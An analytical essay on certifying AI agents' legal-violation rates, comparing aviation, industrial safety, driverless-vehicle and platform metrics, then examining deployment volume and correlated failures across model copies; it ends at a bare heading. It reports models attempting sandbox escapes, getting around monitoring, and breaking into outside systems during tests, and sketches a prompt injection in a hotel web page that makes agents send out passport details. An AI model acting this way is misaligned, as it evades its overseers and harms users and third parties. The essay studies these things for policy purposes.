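Checking that total would require analysing every system on the aircraft at once, which the regulators considered impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour. An older European guidance document, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes the figure of 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily".

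*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine Vertical, gives a different history. It starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so a target of one per 10 million would have been a fourfold improvement. In the FAA's version, the target roughly matched what aircraft already achieved. In both versions, the target was set by starting from the accident record and deciding how much of it to tolerate.

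Splitting the total lets a manufacturer test one system at a time, but the overall limit holds only if there are no more failure conditions than assumed. If an aircraft had 300 of them, each at its limit, they would cause three accidents per 10 million hours instead of one. A certifier could likewise divide a limit of one violation per 10,000 tasks among 100 legal duties, allowing one violation per million tasks for each. If the agent's work involved 300 duties, it could meet the limit for each duty and still have three times the violations allowed overall.

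Vertical's article argues for counting hours rather than flights because the time people spend exposed to a risk relates best to their lives. That seems right for an engine, which can fail at any point in the flight, but less convincing for something that matters only at landing. Suppose a fault has a two in a billion chance of causing a crash at each landing. On one-hour flights, that is two crashes per billion flight hours, which is over the limit. On ten-hour flights, it is 0.2 per billion, well under the limit, although each landing is just as dangerous.

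The FAA's list of accepted probabilities for weather and flying conditions gives some per flight, such as a strong headwind during takeoff and landing, and others per flight hour, such as extreme turbulence. A few are given both ways, and they imply very different flight lengths. The two figures for stalls are consistent with flights of about 1.7 hours, while those for exceeding the maximum operating speed imply flights of nearly seven hours. The figures come from different studies, which presumably covered different flights. Anyone who converts a rate per task into a rate per hour also needs to know where the typical task length came from.

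The FAA doesn't rely on the hourly rate alone. It says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also doesn't allow any single failure that could bring down the aircraft, however unlikely.

Faults that nobody notices have a separate limit. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a crash requires two failures: one that the crew would notice and one that can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours. The chance of the first during a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 4 million, and the chance that the second is already present is 4 in 1,000, so the chance of both is 1 in a billion per flight. The design still does not comply, because the chance that the hidden fault is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

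An agent service could have the same problem if it relies on a filter to block unlawful payments. If the filter stops working for a month and the agent attempts no unlawful payments in that time, the violation rate stays at zero. To catch the failure, a certifier would also need to measure the share of time that the filter is out of order.

Hours work as a unit for aircraft partly because airliners all fly at similar speeds. AI agents' speeds vary more, and a hardware upgrade can speed up the same model overnight. Suppose the hypothetical agent service takes ten minutes to complete a task of 50 actions. At one violation per million actions, it averages one violation per 3,300 hours of work. If an upgrade cuts the time to one minute, the rate rises to one per 330 hours, even though the agent does exactly the same things for each user. A developer could pass an hourly threshold by making its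 agent slower.

The hourly limit also covers only failures of the aircraft's systems, which by the British estimate accounted for a tenth of severe accidents, so "one in a billion" is not the chance of a crash.

### Per demand or per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the supply when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The standard sets its limits in two units, which the testing company Intertek (2026) lists. One of them is the demand, an occasion on which the system has to act.

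| Level | Used rarely: chance of failure per demand | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

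The border between rare and frequent use is one demand a year, according to a safety guide by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

A cut-off valve may sit idle for years. If it breaks in March and the pressure doesn't rise until October, the fault causes no harm before October, and it might cause none then if somebody has tested and repaired the valve in the meantime. So the standard limits the chance that the valve is broken when the plant needs it.

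The light beam that stops a factory press when a worker reaches in may have to act 100 times a day. If it breaks, a worker could get hurt within minutes. The beam's failure rate is therefore practically the same as the rate of dangerous events, so the standard limits the failure rate directly.

The two scales fit together through the number of demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a guide by a maker of industrial controls, explains that the permitted chance of failure per demand follows from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of dangerous events:

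permitted failures per demand = tolerable dangerous events per hour ÷ demands per hour

If a system gets one demand a year and fails on 1 in 100 demands, a dangerous event occurs once in 100 years, or 876,000 hours. That is close to the hourly limit for SIL 2, which is once in a million hours. The two scales match this closely at every level because the limits in the two columns always differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year.

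The scales give different ratings when demands are more or less frequent than that. A system that fails on 1 in 200 demands is at SIL 2 on the scale for rare use. The table converts that rate to failures per hour.

| Demands | One dangerous failure in | Level on the hourly scale |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 2,000 years (17.5 million hours) | SIL 3 |
| One a year | 200 years (1.75 million hours) | SIL 2 |
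| One a week | 4 years (34,000 hours) | Too unreliable for SIL 1 |
| 100 a day | 2 days (48 hours) | Too unreliable for SIL 1 |

IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, allows either measure for systems with frequent demands and gives no guidance on how to choose, as the Norwegian research institutions NTNU and SINTEF point out. The system with weekly demands could then rate acceptably in one unit and very poorly in the other.

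Agents also face some legal questions rarely and others all the time. Suppose the agent at Maria's firm handles one export a year that might need a licence, but handles customers' personal data 100 times a day. If it gets 1 in 200 of each kind of question wrong, it will break export law about once in 200 years and data protection law about every other day. A limit of 1 in 200 per opportunity might be tolerable for exports but would probably be too high for personal data. For a question that comes up constantly, the certifier needs a limit on violations over a period of time.

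The threshold of one demand a year applies to a single installation, though. If each of the hypothetical service's 10 million users faces the export question once a year, the service as a whole faces it about every three seconds. The same law could therefore call for a rate per opportunity on the certificate for Maria's firm, which rarely faces the question, and an annual limit on the certificate for the developer, which faces it constantly.

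Also, unlike a valve, which has no influence over how often the pressure rises, an agent can lower its violation rate per demand by seeking out situations where it is easy to comply.

Both scales count only dangerous failures. If the valve shuts when the pressure is normal, the plant loses production, but this doesn't affect the valve's safety level. The equivalent failure for an agent would be refusing a lawful request, so an agent that refused everything would meet the strictest level in either unit.

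### Driverless vehicles in the EU

A manufacturer that wants EU approval for a fully automated vehicle has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a number for this only in a footnote, which suggests that one death per 10 million hours of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for putting such vehicles on the market. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

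Manufacturers may replace this figure with another measure if they can show that it leads to the same absence of unreasonable risk. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, lists injury rate, collision rate and impact energy as possibilities in its guidance on the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment mostly about cars that park themselves, left the figure unchanged.

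Deaths per hour of operation count pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers, which a rate per user would not. But the same hourly limit allows very different risks per kilometre. It allows one death per billion kilometres for a truck that averages 100 km/h on the motorway, but one per 150 million for a shuttle bus that averages 15 km/h, nearly seven times as many deaths for the same distance. The hours a robotaxi spends driving empty between fares also count in the denominator, even though no passenger is at risk.

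The accident data behind the figure include drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider how well a competent and careful human drives, where such data exist, and the JRC notes that the suggested figure doesn't account for this. It also says that manufacturers may consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles. An agent that matched the average human's rate of lawbreaking might likewise disappoint the people who deal with it.

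Road tests can't confirm such a low rate before a vehicle goes on sale. EU rules for small series cap a fully automated model at 1,500 new registrations a year. If all 1,500 vehicles ran for ten hours a day, they would take almost two years to complete 10 million hours. By then, a model at the maximum allowed fatality rate would on average have killed one person.

The JRC therefore accepts simulations. In one approach, the manufacturer runs the driving system through many dangerous scenarios and weights each result by how often the scenario occurs on real roads. The JRC notes that real crash data are hard to match to the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate. Violation rates from agent tests with built-in traps also need to be weighted by how often such situations occur in real use.

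The regulation gives a figure for deaths but none for lawbreaking. It requires the vehicle to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The 2026 amendment adds pass-or-fail tests for self-parking cars, including one that checks whether the car gives way to traffic when it leaves a parking space.

It is reasonable to set a rate for deaths but require cars to obey traffic law without exception, because this doesn't suggest that running some number of red lights is acceptable. But a handful of pass-or-fail tests are unlikely to catch a car that fails to give way once in 10,000 times. The death rate won't reveal such a fault either, unless somebody dies. When a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo's have done, the number of deaths doesn't change if no child is crossing.

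### Views instead of posts

Online platforms have a similar choice when they measure how much of their content breaks their rules. YouTube and Meta estimate offending content's share of all views rather than its share of all posts, and Meta calls this measure prevalence. Reviewers check a sample to produce the estimate.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, 1,000 of which break its rules, and 100 million views in total. The rule-breaking posts make up 0.1% of all posts, however often people view them. If each gets ten views, together they account for 0.01% of all views. If one of these posts instead gets 20 million views, that share rises to about 20%.

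A rate based on views measures how often people come across the material, so a platform can lower it by removing the material quickly. But every view counts equally, even though a false accusation that reaches only 12 people can ruin someone's life if one of them is the victim's employer. A platform can also lower the rate without removing anything, by getting its users to watch more harmless videos.

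For an agent, the closest equivalent to a view is a person reached by a violation. Counting the people reached would distinguish the conference mailing from Maria's false claim to be a student, but it wouldn't show that the airline lost money while most email recipients lost a few seconds.

### Thresholds in AI law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats testing much as the driving regulation does. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This provision leaves the number and the unit to be settled case by case. One provider could define its threshold per action and another could define it per user, and the two percentages would look comparable to anyone who didn't check the units.

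California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incidents it covers include conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Measuring a legal violation rate requires a similar hypothetical test.

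The unit in this definition is the incident, so the definition is closer to HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 people than to a violation rate. It suits a cyberattack on a power grid. But if an agent cheated 20 million people out of $100 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, and the definition might apply only if a court treated the losses as one incident rather than 20 million.

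## How does deployment volume turn a small rate into many violations?

A certified threshold limits a rate, but the number of violations it permits also depends on deployment volume, which is the number of actions, tasks, episodes or users that an agent service handles in a given period:

expected violations = mean violations per unit × number of units

The expected number is an average over many repetitions of the same period, so the count in any one week can be higher or lower.

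The hypothetical agent service handles 10 billion actions a week. At one violation per million actions, it commits about 10,000 violations a week. Counting by task gives the same total, since 200 million tasks at one violation per 20,000 tasks also produce 10,000 violations. The choice of unit doesn't affect the total as long as the rate and the volume use the same one.

Correlation between violations doesn't change the expected total either, because expected counts add even when violations cluster. It only changes how far a given week's count is likely to be from the average.

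### What 1 in 10,000 permits

Suppose a certifier sets the violation threshold at 1 in 10,000 and counts each violation separately, but doesn't specify the unit. The table shows how many violations the threshold would allow the service under each possible unit. A user-year is one year of use by one user.

| Unit | Units a week | Violations permitted a week | Violations permitted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
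| Action | 10 billion | 10 billion ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000 | 52 million |
| Task | 200 million | 200 million ÷ 10,000 = 20,000 | 1.04 million |
| Episode | 50 million | 50 million ÷ 10,000 = 5,000 | 260,000 |
| User-year | 10 million ÷ 52 = 192,000 | 192,000 ÷ 10,000 = 19 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 violations a week, the agent would pass if its rate were measured per action or per task, but fail if it were measured per episode or per user-year.

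The permitted totals would be higher if the threshold limited the share of units affected rather than the mean number of violations per unit. If every affected episode had ten violations, a limit of 1 in 10,000 episodes would permit 50,000 violations a week instead of 5,000.

A certifier can also work backwards from the total. The service takes 520 billion actions a year, so to expect fewer than one violation a year, the developer would need a rate below 1 in 520 billion, or about 2 in a trillion. The agent's actual rate is 520,000 times higher. Even at one violation per billion actions, the service would commit 520 a year.

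Even with an expected total of one violation a year, about 63% of years would have at least one if violations are independent. For a 90% chance of a year without any, the rate would have to be about one in 5 trillion.

### How much work agents do

The service is invented, but some people already use agents about as heavily as its users do. In the data behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 406 engineers at one firm made 3.1 million agent calls in about six weeks, or roughly 1,300 per engineer per week. These are calls to a model, which don't always lead to actions. Over five of those weeks, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the engineer at the 10th.

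Most people who use coding agents seem to use them far less than the firm's engineers do. МирТесен's *Масштабное исследование GitHub Copilot раскрыло особенности ИИ-агентов в кодинге*, a Russian summary of research on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, describes June 2026 data on 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. That is about 55 calls per user per week, less than a twentieth of the engineers' figure. Across all these users, though, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would still permit 76,000 violations that month if the unit were a call, 1,300 if it were a session and 27 if it were a user-year.

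Volume can also grow quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If each user gave the agent as much work as before, OpenAI would have had to cut the violation rate by more than 80% in those six months to keep the total number of violations from rising.

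The amount of work per user probably changed, though. Over the same period, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once. The number of actions may therefore have grown faster than the number of users. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the company's internal data.

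*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) offers partial evidence of the trend. In the open-source projects it followed, the share of commits (saved code changes) attributed to AI agents rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots.

But growth in one product may not last. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions in which Copilot's cloud agent worked on GitHub projects, shows a peak of about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 and a fall to about 840 a day by September. If the violation rate per session had stayed constant, daily violations would have fallen by 72% without the agent getting any better at following the law.

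The same dataset has a spike in sessions that probably doesn't reflect extra work by the agent. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions were requests for code reviews, which are rare in the data at other times. GitHub seems to have briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. They nearly tripled the count for those two weeks, so multiplying it by the usual violation rate would have predicted violations for thousands of sessions in which none could occur.

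### Rates from tests and volumes from real use

In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources mentioned escapes from sandboxes (isolated test environments), hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitoring. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the cases.

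The same sources said the total could get so high because the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sought to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000. This is only a rough comparison, because the cases under investigation involve several models and many kinds of misbehaviour, and some occurred outside tests.

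Mills also notes that the 1.5% comes from adversarial tests in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. An agent can book a flight or file an expense claim without escaping, so multiplying 1.5% by the hypothetical service's 200 million weekly tasks would wrongly predict 3 million escape attempts a week.

The rate and the volume have to describe the same situations. When an agent faces several kinds, the evaluator should calculate a total for each and then add them:

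expected violations = (rate in situation A × number of A) + (rate in situation B × number of B) + …

Suppose one in 100,000 of the service's tasks is impossible without an escape. The service then gets 2,000 such tasks a week, and an attempt rate of 1.5% produces 30 attempts. The rate for ordinary tasks has to be measured separately, because it can't be estimated from adversarial tests. If the agent tried to escape in one ordinary task in 10 million, that would add another 20 attempts a week. (Both frequencies are invented.) A rate too low for most tests to detect could therefore produce two-thirds as many attempts as the 1.5% rate.

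The safeguards have to match as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model's behavior as an agent that Anthropic ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A rate from those tests could overstate the number of violations in the released product, even if the tasks were identical.

In a real example, Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had meant to run the tests without internet access. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident, involving one run, among transcripts the search had missed.

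Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, and measured how often its models would take a severely harmful action.

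| Where Anthropic looked | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wide search | 7 runs in 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Cyber tests with possible internet access, first search | 6 runs in 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated exercise, Mythos 5 | Not stated as a count | About 80% |
| Simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Not stated as a count | About 30% |

These rates are compatible because the 80% is for a model in a situation built to bring out the behaviour, while 1 in 69 million averages over a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The lowest rate may be too low, because the search depended on Claude to recognise serious incidents.

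Even the 1 in 69 million figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, since the transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and training. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That sounds plausible, but it is a judgement, and estimating the number of break-ins by the public's agents would still require a measured rate from ordinary use.

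The number of incidents in tests also depends on what the company chooses to test. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has expanded its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A company that runs more of these tests will probably record more incidents, even if its models are improving.

Searching through so much data is expensive. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate its agents' unauthorised activity. A certifier who wants only a total can estimate it by checking a random sample and multiplying the sample's violation rate by the deployment volume, but that doesn't identify the victims.

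### The forecast of a weekly air crash

In the 1990s, aviation experts worried that growing air traffic would lead to more accidents if the accident rate stayed the same. Weener (1992), a Boeing engineer, wrote in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that the world's airlines had been losing about 1.5 jets per million flights for 15 years. He expected the rate to decline gradually, but traffic to grow so much that there could be five more accidents a year by 2005. He warned that the public would see the rising count as a decline in safety.

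The number of fatal airline accidents rose at first. FlightGlobal notes that there were more in the 1990s than in the 1980s, despite newer aircraft and major safety campaigns.

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing forecast that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, estimated that fatal commercial accidents in the United States could rise from six a year to nine by 2007. The commission recommended that government and industry cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

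By 2007, the US rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights had fallen by 65%, against a target of 80%, according to Purser (2007) in *The Two Worlds of Aviation*. Purser also says that the rate fell from one accident per 2 million departures to one per 4.5 million, which would be a drop of only 56%. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) describes two of the changes behind the improvement. Airlines had begun to analyse data from safe flights to find small problems before they caused a crash, and new warning systems compared an aircraft's position with a database of mountains and buildings.

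The weekly crashes did not happen. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) counted 17 major accidents involving commercial jets worldwide in 2007 and 19 in 2008. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists six jets destroyed or damaged beyond repair in 2025, out of 33.1 million departures. The count excludes Air India Flight 171 because the cause of that crash was still officially undetermined. At the old rate of 1.5 per million departures, airlines would have lost about 50 jets in 2025, or roughly one a week.

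The forecast was calculated correctly but didn't come true, because the rate fell. In Boeing's figures, departures rose by 22% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. Multiplying 1.22 by 0.4 gives 0.49, and the number of fatal accidents did fall by about half.

Agent developers may have much less time than airlines had to offset growing volume by lowering their violation rate. Airlines needed to cut their accident rate by only 18% to offset a 22% rise in departures, and they had ten years to do it. The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in six months.

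### Limiting the rate or the total

A certifier who worries about such growth could cap the number of violations a firm's agents commit each year instead of their rate.

A rate cap treats firms of different sizes alike. The limit on Maria's risk per booking is the same whether her agent comes from a start-up or from a company with 10 million users. A firm may commit more violations as it grows, but only in proportion to the work it does for people. Under a total cap, a firm already at the limit would have to halve its violation rate if it doubled its useful work, even though the growth hadn't raised anyone's individual risk.

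From society's point of view, though, five times as many frauds do five times as much harm, even if the agents also made five times as many honest bookings. A rate cap puts no limit on this growth. It also accounts for useful work only if its denominator measures that work. Padding tasks with harmless actions, dividing them among sub-agents or signing up users who barely use the service can all lower a rate without reducing the total number of violations.

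Total caps also have problems, as the following table shows. In the table, every user gives the agent 1,040 tasks a year, as in the hypothetical service.

| Users | Tasks a year | Violations permitted by a rate cap of 1 in 10,000 tasks | Rate permitted by a total cap of 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.4 million | 1,040 | 1 in 104 tasks |
| 1 million | 1.04 billion | 104,000 | 1 in 10,400 tasks |
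| 10 million | 10.4 billion | 1.04 million | 1 in 104,000 tasks |

Under the total cap, the smallest firm could average ten violations per user per year and still pass, so a certificate would give its users almost no information.

A cap on each firm's total violations could even increase the overall number. The hypothetical service's agent commits 520,000 violations a year, so to get below a cap of 100,000 without improving the agent, the firm would have to turn away about 8 million of its 10 million users. If those users moved to two dozen smaller rivals whose agents broke the law five times as often, the total across all firms would rise to about 2.2 million, even though each firm stayed under its cap.

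Or the company could split into six firms with equal numbers of users. Each firm would have about 87,000 violations a year and pass, even though the agents' behavior would not have changed.

A regulator could prevent this by counting all firms that use the same model together. But then a travel agency could lose its certificate because a bank it has never dealt with used the model heavily. Making the developer responsible for the total avoids that, provided the developer can see how its customers use the model. It may not be able to if they run the model on their own computers.

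Another option is a cap for the whole economy, with firms trading permits under it, as they do for carbon emissions in the EU. This would remove the incentive for firms to split up. But emissions permits cover a lawful activity, and few legislatures would want to sell permits for fraud.

### Thresholds that tighten with volume

A certifier could apply whichever of the two caps is stricter. With the numbers in the table, the firm with 10,000 users would have to stay below 1 violation in 10,000 tasks, and the firm with 10 million users below 1 in 104,000. The hypothetical agent, with 1 violation in 20,000 tasks, would pass until the service reached about 1.9 million users. Weener used the same reasoning when he calculated how low the accident rate would have to go to keep the number of accidents from rising with traffic.

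It seems fair to expect more of larger firms because their improvements prevent more violations for the same money. Suppose a fix costs $1 million a year and prevents one violation per 10 million actions. It would prevent 52,000 violations a year in a service with 10 million users, at about $19 each, but only 52 in a service with 10,000 users, at about $19,000 each. A regulator that required developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as HSE does, would probably demand the fix from the larger service but might not from the smaller one.

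The combined rule still rewards large firms for splitting up. A milder version would weaken this incentive, but not remove it, by letting the permitted total grow with the square root of volume. A firm with 100 times the volume could have ten times the violations, so its permitted rate would be one-tenth as high. If a firm split into ten equal firms, they could together commit about three times as many violations as the original, compared with ten times as many under a fixed cap per firm.

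If volume grows fast, an agent could pass certification in January and fail in June without any change in its behaviour, because its users had given it more work. The certificate could state the highest volume it covers, and the developer would have to demonstrate a lower violation rate before exceeding it. Developers would then know the limit in advance, and the certifier wouldn't have to withdraw an agent that millions of people had come to rely on.

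### Violations that humans would have committed

One objection to any limit on total violations by AI is that agents may replace people who break the law more often. If an agent takes over a bookkeeper's work and commits half as many violations, the AI total rises but the combined total for people and AI falls. A limit on the AI total could then leave the work with bookkeepers who commit more violations.

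Whether agents reduce the overall number depends on how much of their work replaces human work:

net change = violations by agents − violations that humans would have committed

Suppose that without agents, people would have done half of the service's 10.4 billion tasks a year, and nobody would have done the rest. The agents commit 520,000 violations across all these tasks. If people commit one violation per 5,000 tasks, they would have committed 1.04 million on their half, so the agents reduce the total by 520,000. If people commit one per 50,000, they would have committed 104,000, so the agents increase the total by 416,000.

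In this example, total violations stay the same if humans commit one violation per 10,000 tasks, twice the agents' rate. An agent that is only as law-abiding as a human therefore adds violations if it also creates new work. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that agents should obey the law at least as rigorously as humans do would not prevent this increase.

To use the net change in a certificate, somebody would have to measure the human rate per task, on the same kinds of tasks and with the same rule for counting violations. Police and court records wouldn't be enough, because they miss offences that nobody reports and don't show how many tasks people completed lawfully. The developer would also have an incentive to claim that its agents replace unusually dishonest people.

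Agents may also add different kinds of violations from the ones they prevent. If agents commit less tax fraud than bookkeepers but send more unlawful advertising, the total number of violations could fall while people who never dealt with an agent or a bookkeeper get more spam.

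## What changes when many copies of one model fail together?

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of one model for a day, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of a violation. The firm should expect an average of one violation a day (1,000 × 0.1%), whether or not the copies' failures are related. But the relationship between failures affects how the violations are spread across days. If the copies are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, and more than five violations occur on only about one day in 1,700. If the copies always behave identically, 99.9% of days have no violations, and on the remaining 0.1% all 1,000 copies commit one.

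### How correlation spreads out the count

The **intraclass correlation**, r, measures how much more alike the outcomes within one group are than outcomes from different groups. Here, a group is all the copies running on one day. If r is 0, two copies on the same day are no more alike than two copies on different days. If r is 1, all copies on a given day do the same thing. For M copies, each with probability p of a violation, the number of copies with a violation has this variance:

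variance = Mp(1 − p)[1 + (M − 1)r]

If the copies were independent, the variance would be Mp(1 − p). The part in square brackets accounts for correlation between pairs of copies. Each copy can be paired with M − 1 others, and r measures how strongly the outcomes in each pair are correlated.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the count typically is from its average. With 1,000 copies and p = 0.1%, it is about 1 if r is 0, 10 if r is 0.1 (where the bracket equals 100.9), and 32 if r is 1.

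The same r can still describe very different risks. Both middle rows of the table have an r of about 0.1.

| Arrangement | Average per day | Standard deviation | Days without a violation | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 1 | 1 | 37% | More than 5 violations on 1 day in 1,700 |
| On 1 day in 100, every copy has a 10% risk; otherwise none | 1 | 10 | 99% | About 100 violations on 1 day in 100 |
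| 10% of violations come from a fault that affects all copies at once | 1 | 10 | 41% | 1,000 violations on 1 day in 10,000 |
| Identical copies | 1 | 32 | 99.9% | 1,000 violations on 1 day in 1,000 |

In a large service, even a tiny correlation between episodes can make weekly violation totals vary much more. The hypothetical agent service handles 50 million episodes a week and expects 10,000 violations, with one violation in each affected episode. If episodes are independent, the standard deviation is 100, so nearly every week's total will be between 9,700 and 10,300. If the correlation r is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 22,000. The service would have that correlation if, for example, it had no violations in five weeks out of six and 60,000 in the sixth.

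Correlation also affects how long the first violation takes to appear. A single copy with a 0.1% daily risk takes 1,000 days on average. With 1,000 independent copies, the average wait is 1.6 days. With 1,000 identical copies, it is still 1,000 days, and then all of them commit the violation at once. More copies bring the first violation sooner only to the extent that they fail separately. A developer running identical copies therefore misses the early warning that independent copies would give while the damage is still small.

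### Four reasons for failing together

Copies share weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. If a tax rule changes after training, every copy that prepares a return may apply the old rule. But copies working on unrelated tasks won't necessarily fail on the same day. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same request. In Tian and colleagues' tests with forbidden items, though, the situation mattered much more than chance.

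A shared update or prompt can cause violations in ordinary situations. If a developer tells every copy to "always get the lowest fare", agents that bought tickets honestly the day before might start claiming student discounts for passengers who aren't students.

An attacker can also reuse one trick on many copies. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a hotel's web page that makes agents send over their users' passport details. The attacker can try different wordings on one copy until one works, then expect it to work on many others. Fooling one human travel agent teaches a con artist much less about how to fool the next.

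Finally, copies can influence each other. If one agent posts a stolen password where others can find it, the others become more likely to break into the account. This can also happen between agents built on different models.

The remedy depends on why the agents fail together. Keeping them from communicating would stop them from influencing each other, but it wouldn't protect against a faulty update they all receive.

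### Separate programs with the same failures

Before language models were a concern, software engineers hoped to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program separately. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among them would almost always be right.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others, so every team is more likely to get them wrong. Call the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input that input's difficulty. For two programs given the same random input:

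chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on a hard tenth of inputs and never on the rest, so their average failure rate is 0.1%. If two programs' failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But both actually fail on one in 100,000 (10% × 1% × 1%), ten times as often.

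This is the same correlation as in the formula for copies, because r equals the variance of difficulty divided by p(1 − p). In this example r is about 0.009. If 1,000 programs all received the same input, that correlation would roughly triple the standard deviation of the number that failed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

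The experiment tested student-written programs on one problem, so the factor of ten isn't a general constant. But the experiment does show that having separate authors isn't enough to make programs fail independently, and copies of one model don't even have separate authors.

The **beta-factor model**, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, is a simple way to calculate the effect of shared causes. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with all its backups. Suppose a tank has two cut-off valves, each of which fails on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. If beta is 10%, a shared cause disables both on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Adding a third valve of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

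When a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's payments, both copies can make the same mistake. If the agent proposes an unlawful payment once in 1,000 tasks and the checker independently misses one in 1,000 of these, one task in a million ends in an unlawful payment. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading of the law that the checker shares, about one task in 2,000 ends in an unlawful payment.

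For rare violations, beta is roughly equal to r, so if shared faults cause 10% of the violations among 1,000 copies, r is about 0.1. But the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause affects every copy, so it overstates the size of failures that affect only some of them.

### Waymo's school buses

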